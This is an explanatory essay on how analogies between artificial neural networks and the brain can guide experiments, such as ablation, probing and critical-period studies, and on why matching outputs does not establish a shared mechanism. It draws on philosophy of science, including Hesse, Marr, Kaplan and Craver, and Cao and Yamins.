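# Analogies between neural networks and the brain: their use in designing experiments and their limits as explanations of mechanism

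## Neural networks, brains and what counts as a mechanism

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a great many small, similar calculations. These networks recognise faces in photographs, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the vocabulary for them comes from the study of brains and minds. Engineers speak of neurons, learning, attention and memory, and researchers who examine the insides of trained networks speak of lesions and of what the network "knows". *Artificial brains are helping scientists study the real thing* (The Economist, 2023) observed that these networks are usually described as "loosely inspired" by the brain, and that scientists in both fields are quick to add that the analogy is very rough. Both the description and the caveat are correct, but they don't help much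 in deciding which experiment to run on a network or what to conclude from the result. Those decisions require some knowledge of what networks and brains consist of.

### Units, layers and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit. Engineers often call it a neuron, though the word belongs first to the biological cell. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function is the rectifier, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. Take a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and bias 0.1:

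(0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7

The sum is positive, so the rectifier passes it on and the output is 0.7. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.3 and the output is 0. Researchers call this output the unit's activation, and they use the same word for the list of values that a group of units computes for a given input.

Engineers stack units in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without the rectifier or another nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. In networks that identify objects in images, early layers typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and later ones to larger patterns such as ears or faces.

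Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and improving them by gradient descent. A program measures the error of the output, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the right output for the unit above was 1. The squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Its slope is −0.6 with respect to the first weight, −0.3 with respect to the second (whose input was half as large) and −0.6 with respect to the bias. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from the corresponding value gives weights of 0.86 and −0.37 and a bias of 0.16. The output becomes 0.835 and the squared error drops to about 0.027. Training a large network repeats this process for billions of weights over a vast number of examples.

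A weight in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates each weight's share of the error by passing error terms backwards from the last layer to the first. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made the method widely known in 1986, and according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the idea did not come directly from neuroscience. In *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues saw little evidence that the brain changes its connections in this way, though they noted recent theories that it does something similar.

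### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Their basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, so that each position in the text has its own vector. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a much later layer can still use what an early layer computed.

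In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, calculating for each text how much to take from each position. A block of ordinary units then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program selects a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

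Within one such run, activity passes from the first layer to the last and never back. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* makes a related point, describing transformers as strikingly unlike brains because they lack internal dynamics and any ability to tell time. There is, however, a loop through the text, because each new token becomes part of the next input.

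### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a living cell that receives signals on branching arms, called dendrites, and sends them along a fibre, called the axon. Its contacts with other cells are called synapses. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. When the excitation is strong enough, the receiving neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its axon and triggers the release of neurotransmitters there. According to Quanta Magazine, the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

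A unit's weights correspond to the strengths of a neuron's synapses, with negative weights standing for inhibitory ones. Its weighted sum corresponds to the pooling of signals in the cell, and its activation to the rate at which the cell fires. Firing rate is a choice of interpretation, because a spike either happens or does not, so an activation of 0.7 has to stand for something spread over time, such as a number of spikes per second. Some cells do signal by firing rate. The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb gives the example of a neuron in maggots, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. But the timing and pattern of spikes can also matter, and a unit's single number doesn't represent them. It also has no obvious way to represent neuromodulators, slower chemical signals that spread across whole regions and change how many cells respond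 at once. Even one neuron's response to its inputs is so complicated that imitating it takes a network several layers deep.

Brains also have many recurrent connections, which form loops that return activity to the cells it came from. In one widely studied account of working memory, which Macpherson and colleagues review, a stimulus starts activity in such a loop, and the loop sustains it after the stimulus has gone. Engineers have built recurrent artificial networks too, partly with this in mind, so only some artificial networks, including transformers, lack these loops.

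### Where the shared vocabulary came from

The neural vocabulary predates any working neural network technology. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the neuron as a switch that fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active together and stays silent if any inhibitory synapse is active. They proved that loop-free nets of these switches can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over statements about which inputs fired at which recent moments, provided the combination is false when no input fired.

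McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays. In their net, the "warm" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and had stopped by the next step. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps. The net reproduces the illusion, but McCulloch and Pitts added that other assumptions about the receptors, with different wiring, would reproduce it equally well, and that indefinitely many wirings would produce any given behaviour of their nets. Their nets had fixed connections, so to represent learning they replaced a net that changes with experience by an equivalent one that does not, and warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Cobb told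 Quanta Magazine that the 1943 framework is "complete rubbish" because nervous systems have nothing like that wiring. His criticism is fair as biology, but McCulloch and Pitts had said in the paper that they chose among physical assumptions for convenience.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a model closer to the biological brain. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) argued that earlier theorists, struck by the "functional similarity" between a neuron and a computer's on-off switch, had asked how any physical system might perceive or remember, when they should have asked how the brain does. His perceptron had a "retina" of sensory points, a set of association units with largely random connections to the retina, and response units. An association unit fired when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reached a threshold, so it is the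 unit from the worked example with a sharp step in place of the rectifier. The perceptron learned by strengthening the output of the association units that had been active. Rosenblatt's theory predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 92% chance of responding correctly to a figure from the training set and an 85% chance for a new one. He acknowledged that a perceptron could learn to name a colour or a shape but generally could not handle a request such as naming the object to the left of the square.

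The press was less restrained, with the New York Times reporting that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Days later, the same newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and insisted that the perceptron was a simplified model of the brain and not an invention for recognising patterns. But he was partly to blame, because his article in his laboratory's magazine (Rosenblatt, 1958) had announced the imminent birth of a machine with human qualities, under a line that promised one that "responds like the human mind". The article also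 showed diagrams of a brain and a perceptron side by side and listed the differences between them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such perceptrons could solve only a narrow range of problems, and funding for AI then fell steeply in the 1970s.

### Function, mechanism and Marr's three levels

McCulloch and Pitts's remark about the many nets behind one illusion depends on the distinction between mechanism and functional similarity, as does the rest of this discussion. A mechanism consists of a system's parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour being explained. Two systems are functionally similar when they do the same job or show the same pattern of effects, regardless of which parts are responsible. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, and at noon on a clear day they may agree to within minutes. But a circuit in the watch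 counts the vibrations of a crystal, while the sundial's rod casts a shadow that moves because the Earth turns. No number of agreeing readings at noon would reveal this difference, but carrying both indoors would, because only the watch would still tell the time.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, drew the distinction more finely in his book *Vision* (1982), where he described three levels at which one can study an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and internal representations it uses to solve the problem. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A sundial and a watch match only at the first level. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch roughly match at the first two because both count steady oscillations, although one uses a weight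 and gears and the other uses a crystal and a circuit.

People seldom disagree about the implementational level, since computer chips plainly don't contain cells. The serious disagreement is about the algorithm. If a network and a brain went through the same steps on similar representations, that would be a discovery about how both work, despite their physical differences. Some neuroscientists think there are such similarities to find. Jenelle Feather, for example, told Quanta Magazine that today's networks are much more similar to parts of a real brain than any earlier model was. Her statement compares new models with old ones, and a model can resemble the brain much more than its predecessors did while still reaching its results by different steps.

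### Experimenting on a network

Rosenblatt defined a brain model as a system with known properties that stands in for one with unknown properties. Modern networks only partly meet this definition, because anyone with the model file can read every weight, but nobody can tell from the weights alone how a large model arrives at a given answer. Researchers therefore experiment on networks much as physiologists experiment on animals, and three experimental methods recur throughout this subject.

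Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. A researcher might run a thousand sentences through a model, record the activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict from them whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer in an accessible form, though later layers may not use it.

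In **ablation**, a researcher sets chosen activations to zero, or to their average value, and measures how the output changes. In the worked example, the unit's 0.7 would become 0. Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion and has the same main weakness, which is that removing a part can stop a function the part doesn't itself perform. For example, a watch stops when its battery is removed, even though the battery isn't the part that measures time.

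In **steering**, a researcher finds a direction in the space of activations and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. For example, the direction might be the average difference between activations for polite and for rude text, and the researcher would observe whether adding it makes the output more polite. The nearest biological equivalent is electrical stimulation of the brain. A successful result shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use, because adding a large multiple can produce activations that no normal text would.

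All three methods resemble methods used in neuroscience, which is one reason findings about brains so readily suggest experiments on networks. But an analogy can suggest good experiments without explaining how the network works, as Rosenblatt's perceptron shows. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found that when he damaged the cortex of rats, the loss of memory depended more on how much tissue he removed than on where he removed it. Rosenblatt set out to find a mechanism that would account for this. Under his theory, removing some of a perceptron's association units should barely affect any single association, and as the damage grows, all the associations should get worse together. The analogy led directly to this prediction, and testing it is a good experiment. But a match would not have been very surprising, because Rosenblatt had designed the machine with Lashley's result in mind, and many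 other arrangements that spread a memory over many parts would degrade in the same way. Rosenblatt also acknowledged that the process that stored the memory, a lasting gain in the strength of an active unit, was one whose "biological counterpart has not yet been demonstrated".

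## What an analogy can support and what it cannot

Philosophers of science have long studied the difference between a prediction that an analogy suggests, such as Rosenblatt's about damaged perceptrons, and an explanation of how a system works. Most of their examples come from physics and chemistry, but their account applies to networks and brains with little change. Philosophers begin by sorting the properties of two systems into those they share, those they don't, and those nobody has checked.

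### Hesse's three kinds of analogy

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse compared two systems by writing their corresponding properties side by side in a table. The known similarities make up the positive analogy, and the known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that one system has and that the other may or may not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, part of this vocabulary goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about analogy in 1921. With the brain as the system to argue from and a network as the system to argue about, a short version of Hesse's table looks like this:

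| The brain | The network | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron pools excitatory and inhibitory inputs of different strengths | A unit adds up inputs multiplied by positive and negative weights | Positive |
| Early visual areas respond to edges, later ones to more complex shapes | Early and late layers of object-recognition networks do much the same | Positive |
| Many connections form loops that return activity to its source | Within one run, a transformer's activity passes only forwards | Negative |
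| Neuromodulators change how many cells respond at once | An ordinary unit has no counterpart | Negative |
| Damage to some regions impairs language and spares other abilities | A language model may or may not have units on which language depends in this way | Neutral |
| People can report only a small part of what their brains process | A language model's activations may or may not contain a small reportable part | Neutral |

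Whether a feature counts as a similarity between a network and the brain, a difference, or part of the neutral analogy (features not yet known to be either) depends on which network is compared and when. For example, a network without loops differs from the brain, but engineers can build networks that have them. An experiment on a particular model can also show whether a neutral feature is a similarity or a difference for that model. Backpropagation is part of the neutral analogy for now because nobody knows whether brains do something close to it.

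The neutral analogy is the useful part for designing experiments. Testing a known similarity would mostly repeat old results, and a prediction that ignores a known difference will probably fail for reasons already understood. With a neutral property, the researcher has a definite expectation but doesn't know whether it is right. Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way in 1749, when he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, but nobody knew whether it attracted lightning. Franklin thought it probable, given the other similarities, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." By the same reasoning, what neurologists know about language suggests looking for units whose removal damages a model's language, and the limits on what people can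 report suggest looking for a part of the activations that a model can put into words.

Many neutral properties aren't worth testing. Hesse required a property to have a causal connection with the known similarities, and she rejected analogies in which the two systems differ in something essential to that connection. Suppose a researcher notices that people and transformers can both repeat a phone number from earlier in a conversation, and expects the transformer to hold the number in a loop of activity, as people do according to one account of working memory. This expectation fails Hesse's test because a transformer has no such loop within a run and can retrieve the number from the earlier text instead.

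The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal requirement too strict, since Franklin had only a list of properties that occurred together and no theory of what connected them. But researchers still have to judge which similarities are relevant and can't just count them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Likewise, one equation roughly describes both neurons and units, but that is a reason to expect only those further similarities that depend on the equation.

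### Plausibility and confirmation

A good analogy makes a hypothesis plausible. This may mean that the hypothesis has some probability, or only that it deserves to be tested before the countless other ideas that nobody has ruled out. Confirming it takes new evidence. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs as treatments for spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Researchers had previously seen this effect only with morphine. Meperidine also resembled morphine chemically, so he guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. The resemblance was a good reason to test the guess, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people provided the evidence that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

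An analogy doesn't confirm a hypothesis by itself, because the similarities it rests on are usually already common knowledge, and a hypothesis shouldn't become more probable without new evidence. Some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, therefore give analogy an earlier role in helping to decide which hypotheses deserve a substantial initial probability.

Schaumann's tests showed only that meperidine relieves pain. Aspirin also relieves pain, but it doesn't act on the receptors that morphine binds to, so a drug's function as a painkiller doesn't reveal its mechanism.

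An analogy can be wrong about the mechanism and still be useful for research. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the spectral lines of light for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory later gave a completely different explanation for the lines, but the expectations created by the analogy had helped physicists make new discoveries. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how an unproductive analogy can become entrenched because researchers keep constructing data that conform to it.

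### Arguing backwards from a match

Some neuroscientists treat a match between a network and brain data as a sign that the network works as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated this reasoning into formal logic. They quote papers that move from a correlation between network activity and brain scans to the conclusion that networks "explain" the scans or are a "suitable computational basis" for vision. Written out, the argument runs:

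- If a network matches human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
- This network matches the data.
- So this network does what humans do.

The conclusion follows, but only from a first premise that Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes about anything as complicated as a brain. Scientists do accept the reverse, that a network that works like the brain should match the data. With that premise the argument becomes:

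- If the network works like the brain, it will show effect B.
- It shows B.
- So it works like the brain.

Concluding that a network works like the brain because both produce the same outputs is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a burst pipe can also make a street wet. Similarly, very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. The clockwork one needs winding, but it doesn't follow that the digital one does.

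Whether it is safe to generalise from one case to others depends on the subject. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of an element can generalise to every sample, because the samples are alike in the relevant way. The melting point of one piece of wax is a poor guide to that of the next, because waxes are mixtures. Nobody yet knows the brain's mechanisms well enough to say that generalising from a match between networks and brains is closer to the element case than to the wax case.

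Guest and Martin also noticed a double standard in how researchers treat failures. Some image networks label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that people can't see. If a match with people on ordinary photographs shows that a network sees as they do, this mistake ought to show that it doesn't. Researchers tend to conclude instead that the network needs different training or an additional component.

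Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that scientists can use networks to state many different hypotheses about vision, so one network's failure counts against one hypothesis and not against the use of networks to state others. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, similarly treat modelling brains with networks as a research programme rather than a single theory. Their position is reasonable, but it has to apply to successes too. A match between one network and the brain then counts only in favour of that network, and does little to support the general idea that networks work like brains.

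The charge of fallacy has limits, because almost every scientific theory gains support from predictions that come true. Guest and Martin themselves note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. A match can make it more probable that two systems work alike, though it can't prove it. How much more probable depends on what else could explain the match.

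### How much a successful prediction is worth

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the idea that a network and the brain share a mechanism for some ability. If they do share it, result B has a 90% chance of appearing in the network. The researcher runs the experiment and finds B. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a shared mechanism is

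(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × r)

where r is the probability of finding B if the mechanism isn't shared. If rival accounts make B 80% likely, this comes to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64) = 0.22

and the researcher has learned almost nothing. If rival accounts make B only 10% likely, it comes to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69

and a shared mechanism is now more likely than not. The network did the same thing in both cases, and the analogy predicted it equally well.

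Several things can make B likely without a shared mechanism. The designer may have built B in, as Rosenblatt did with the perceptron. Any system that does the task well may also need B. If nearly every method of learning from photographs produces edge detectors, finding them in a network is weak evidence that it sees as animals do. Language models can also match people by reproducing habits from the human-written text they learn from. A researcher who wants a low value of r should look for a result that would be unexpected under rival accounts, such as an odd pattern of errors that doesn't help with the task and doesn't appear in the training data.

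Collecting more of the easy results adds evidence slowly. In this example, the researcher would need nineteen results with r at 80% to change their confidence as much as one result with r at 10% would. The nineteen would also have to be independent, and several effects that all come from the same training data are not.

If B doesn't appear, the probability of a shared mechanism falls from 0.2 to 0.11 if B was 80% likely under rival explanations, and to 0.03 if it was 10% likely. An experiment that could hardly have supported the analogy can therefore still count substantially against it, so excusing failed predictions ignores more evidence than it may seem to. The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who begins at 0.05 reaches only 0.32 after the result that takes the first researcher to 0.69.

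### What a mechanistic explanation adds

Even strong evidence that two systems share some mechanism may not show what the mechanism is. The Transmitter's *Trading places* illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation with L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. The drug can also cause headaches and involuntary movements. A program might predict which patients will improve from their side effects. But the headaches don't cause the improvement, so a painkiller that stopped them would leave it unchanged. A causal explanation has to keep making correct predictions after interventions like this one. To find the mechanism, researchers must also measure and manipulate the parts of the system.

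Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism responsible. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, to what the parts do, or to how they fit together, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. Otherwise, the model merely redescribes the phenomenon. A formula fitted to old tide tables might forecast high water very accurately and still fail this requirement, because nothing in it corresponds to the moon. A model with terms for the moon's position and gravity can meet it.

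Biologists look for such a mapping by interfering with the proposed parts one at a time. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives examples including drugs that target one kind of receptor, brain stimulation, and gene removal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use ablation and steering for the same purpose in neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field by its search for causal, falsifiable explanations of what happens inside a network.

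A successful intervention on a neural network helps to explain that network. To explain the brain as well, researchers have to find the corresponding part of the brain and show that interfering with it has the corresponding effect. Until then, the network is at best what the philosopher Carl Craver calls a how-possibly model, meaning that it shows one way to produce the behaviour, though the brain may do it differently.

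Not everyone accepts that explanations have to describe a mechanism. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* argues that some models of object recognition and categorisation meet the standards for a good explanation without doing so. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes similar resistance from researchers who study the brain using dynamical systems theory. If this view is right, a network could help to explain a human ability without working as the brain does. But such an explanation would not support the claim that the network and the brain share a mechanism.

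### How abstract a shared mechanism can be

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some networks can meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement as models of the brain, despite the physical differences between networks and brains. They start from how neuroscientists treat real brains. Experimenters who record firing rates and average them over repeated trials discard most of what a neuron does. Experimenters also can't match individual neurons in one monkey's higher visual areas with those in another's, yet they still say that both animals have the same visual system. The ordinary idea of "the same mechanism" therefore already allows for some abstraction and some individual difference.

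Abstraction of this kind can leave out detail and still be accurate. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but as long as the chip runs at a safe speed, an engineer can accurately describe it as a set of logic gates that operate only on ones and zeros. Cao and Yamins suggest that firing rates may be roughly this kind of abstraction from the chemistry of the cell.

They put two limits on how abstract a description can be. One is that it must be runnable, so that a system built to the description performs the task on inputs it hasn't met before. A diagram with a single box for each brain area fails, because it doesn't specify how to get from the pixels of a photograph to the name of an object. The other limit is that the mapping from network to brain must be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal's brain to another's. For higher visual areas, neuroscientists often use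 a linear mapping, which predicts the firing rate of a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of the rates in the same area of another monkey:

rate of target neuron ≈ a₁ × rate of neuron 1 + a₂ × rate of neuron 2 + …

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on stay the same for every image. Cao and Yamins replace the second monkey's neurons with a network's units. If the units predict the target neuron about as well as another monkey's neurons do, Cao and Yamins do not see how the mapping could be more mechanistic without building a separate model for each animal.

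On this basis they conclude that certain image-recognition networks, whose successive layers match successive visual areas, count as abstract mechanistic models of rapid object recognition. They accept that these models leave some neural activity unexplained and lack the brain's feedback connections. They also doubt that Marr's algorithmic level will help settle the matter, since the brain may not follow any short series of steps that each have a clear psychological meaning.

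A test that allows for abstraction is useful only if some systems still fail it, and several do. Cao and Yamins reject a network that predicts a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence as a model of how proteins form, because its layers don't correspond to anything that builds or folds proteins. They also reject a seven-layer network that accurately reproduces the inputs and outputs of a single neuron, because its layers don't match parts of the cell. A network with one enormous layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes, but it also fails, because relating it to a series of visual areas would take a different kind of mapping from the one that relates one monkey's visual areas to another's.

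As the description of a shared mechanism becomes more abstract, it again covers some of these systems. If the order of the visual areas no longer matters, the single enormous layer may qualify. If only inputs and outputs matter, the seven-layer imitation of a neuron also qualifies. The most abstract descriptions, such as "a nonlinear transformation of an input", fit even a thermostat. Guest and Martin agree that brains perform such transformations, but they point out that this is true of everything a brain does and so can't explain any of it. Anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism should therefore be able to name another system that does the same job but that the claim excludes.

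Cao and Yamins can name several, so their claim has content, but it also has weaknesses. A linear mapping may be too permissive. Some visual areas contain a large share of neurons that respond to faces, and Cao and Yamins concede that a linear mapping can make such neurons seem more or less common than they are. They also acknowledge that nobody had recorded enough neurons to know whether the visual areas of two animals match in this way. If networks with very different designs all predicted the neurons about equally well, the match would be evidence only for the features those designs share. The argument also covers only the recognition of objects at a glance, and researchers would have to make the case again for learning or language.

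The most serious weakness is in the evidence about causes. Kaplan and Craver require the relations within a model to correspond to causal relations within the brain, but the evidence that Cao and Yamins cite is mostly about matching patterns of activity and error, which is what encoding models provide. Activity in two systems could match at every stage even if later stages use it in only one of them. A more demanding test would be to damage or stimulate corresponding parts of both systems and see whether the same abilities fail.

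## Experiments on networks borrowed from neuroscience

Researchers can manipulate a network far more easily than a brain. They can control all of its input from the start of training, silence any set of units, and restore an undamaged copy afterwards. Several groups have used this control to repeat experiments that physiologists and neurologists first carried out on animals and patients.

### Critical periods

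A critical period is a window early in life when a temporary sensory deficit can cause permanent damage. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in development led to lasting loss of vision in that eye. Similarly, how well children see after cataract surgery depends on how early the cataract formed and how long it lasted. The usual explanation is that biochemical processes make the brain's connections harder to change as it ages.

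Artificial networks have no such chemistry. If critical periods depend on it, a network should recover from early deprivation once it has had enough normal training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) with a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. They shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which removed fine detail as a cataract would. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training images), they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs, as many as a network trained only on sharp images received.

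The network did not fully recover. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final performance was much worse, with up to three times as many errors. In a second experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point. The blur did most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none later. In kittens deprived of sight in one eye for 10 to 12 days, the harm follows a similar curve with age.

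The control experiments are more informative than the curves. Turning the images upside down early in training did no lasting harm, and adult humans also adapt to inverted vision. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the photographs. Similarly, animals reared in the dark can suffer less than animals reared in the light with a visual deficit. If a lack of information were the only problem, noise would have done more harm than blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network wrongly learns from blurred images that images have no fine structure, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

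The comparison with kittens is loose because the network had one input, all of it blurred, while the kittens had one eye covered and the other open. Achille and colleagues chose the kitten data because they could not find enough measurements from animals with cataracts. Later work, including *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), came closer to the animal experiments by giving a network two input pathways and blurring only one.

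To explain the effect, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. For example, a network with a single weight w that gives the probability of "cat" as p = 1/(1 + e^−w) has Fisher information p(1 − p). When w is 0, p is 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.25, and raising w by 0.1 raises p by about 0.025. When w is 4.6, p is 0.99, the Fisher information is about 0.01, and the same increase in w raises p by less than 0.001. For a large network, they added up the Fisher information for all the weights and treated the total as a measure of how strongly the network's connections were in use.

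This total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even while accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In normal training, the middle layers had the most information. When the blur lasted until epoch 100, the higher layers had most of it, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the sharp images returned. When the blur ended sooner, the network could still partly redistribute the information.

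The evidence for this account of where the damage occurs is correlational, because Achille and colleagues did not change the Fisher information directly to see whether an older network regained its ability to recover. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) instead changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in training and which engineers usually reduce as training goes on. Pawlak reproduced the lasting harm from blurring, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when training switched to sharp images, and the gap in accuracy almost closed. Larger resets led to better recovery.

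Achille and colleagues had already found a critical period when the learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't be the whole cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, and Pawlak's results suggest that a rate this low makes recovery difficult. Achille and colleagues' claim that no amount of further training could overcome the deficit therefore holds only for some training schedules.

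### Critical periods in a network simple enough to analyse

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks without rectifiers. Critical periods therefore don't require a quirk such as rectifiers getting stuck at zero. Without rectifiers, a deep network can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently because the weights in successive layers multiply one another.

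Kleinman and colleagues built a network from two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together. Suppose that each pathway is a chain of D equal weights. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to

(remaining error) × (weight)^(D − 1)

If an early blockage leaves pathway A with weights of 0.4 and pathway B with weights of 0.1, their relative learning speeds depend on depth. With one layer, both pathways learn at the same speed. With two layers, A's weights change 4 times as fast as B's, and with three layers 16 times as fast. A's lead therefore grows in the deeper networks, and once A alone produces the right output, there is no error left for B to learn from. A late blockage changes little, because by then both pathways have already learned their share.

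The model also reproduced a more complex result from animals. In 1972 Guillery covered one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The covered eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged patch would have served. Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from pathway A. After the block ended, B learned only that feature.

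In these two-pathway experiments, though, the whole network ended up with the same input-output function whether or not one pathway had been blocked. The blockage changed which pathway computed that function. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes the effect as a winner-take-all process, in which one half of the network compensates for a defect deliberately introduced in the other.

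To study lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues used a different task, filling in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns from 2,000 known entries. The full table combined five underlying patterns, much as a few tastes might explain most of a table of film ratings. Training first on a table with ten patterns harmed the final result if that first stage was long enough, and the harm increased with the network's depth. A one-layer network showed no such effect because it could not fill in the missing entries even without the earlier training. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the effect disappeared in the deeper network too.

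These experiments show that a critical period doesn't require ageing tissue or any chemical change, but they don't establish what causes critical periods in kittens, whose brains do undergo chemical changes that may act alongside the competition between pathways. If very different kinds of deep learning systems all behave this way, the similarity of the curves is weak evidence that networks and brains share any more specific mechanism. Achille and colleagues wrote that they weren't suggesting that networks are necessarily a valid model of how brains process information.

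The same biological observation can lead to opposite predictions. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) describes work by Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), who also began with childhood cataracts but concluded that early blur can help. Newborns normally have blurry vision. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that children whose cataracts are treated late miss this stage and later struggle to recognise whole faces because their first images are too sharp. Their networks did better when training began with blurred faces. Both results can be right, because Vogelsang and colleagues tested their networks on images with many degrees of blur, while Achille and colleagues measured the lasting harm of early blur to performance on sharp images.

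In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) applied the question to language. Children adopted abroad often lose all conscious knowledge of their first language, yet some relearn its sounds unusually quickly as adults. Plantinga and colleagues trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another. They did not let the learning rate fall, because a falling rate could by itself preserve early learning. In a network switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% the same decoder achieved on scrambled input. Its accuracy on French reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

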